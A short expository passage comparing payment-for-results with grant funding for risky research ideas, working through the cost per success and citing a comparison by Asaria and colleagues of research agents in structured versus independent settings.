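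Payment for results works less well for risky ideas. If a study costs $5,000 and has a 5% chance of success, a seller needs more than $100,000 per success to make a profit, and it has to pay for about 20 studies before it can expect one success. A funder that gives grants would also spend about $100,000 per success, but it would carry the risk itself, so small sellers could take part. It could also require reports on the failures. It would not, however, learn which ideas sellers are willing to risk their own money on.

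No trial has given the same agents the same budget under both systems. In the nearest comparison that Asaria and colleagues cite, 16 agents working in a system with investigators, review panels and reputations produced findings that were more novel and of higher quality than those of agents working independently on the same budget. The comparison did not include payment for results.
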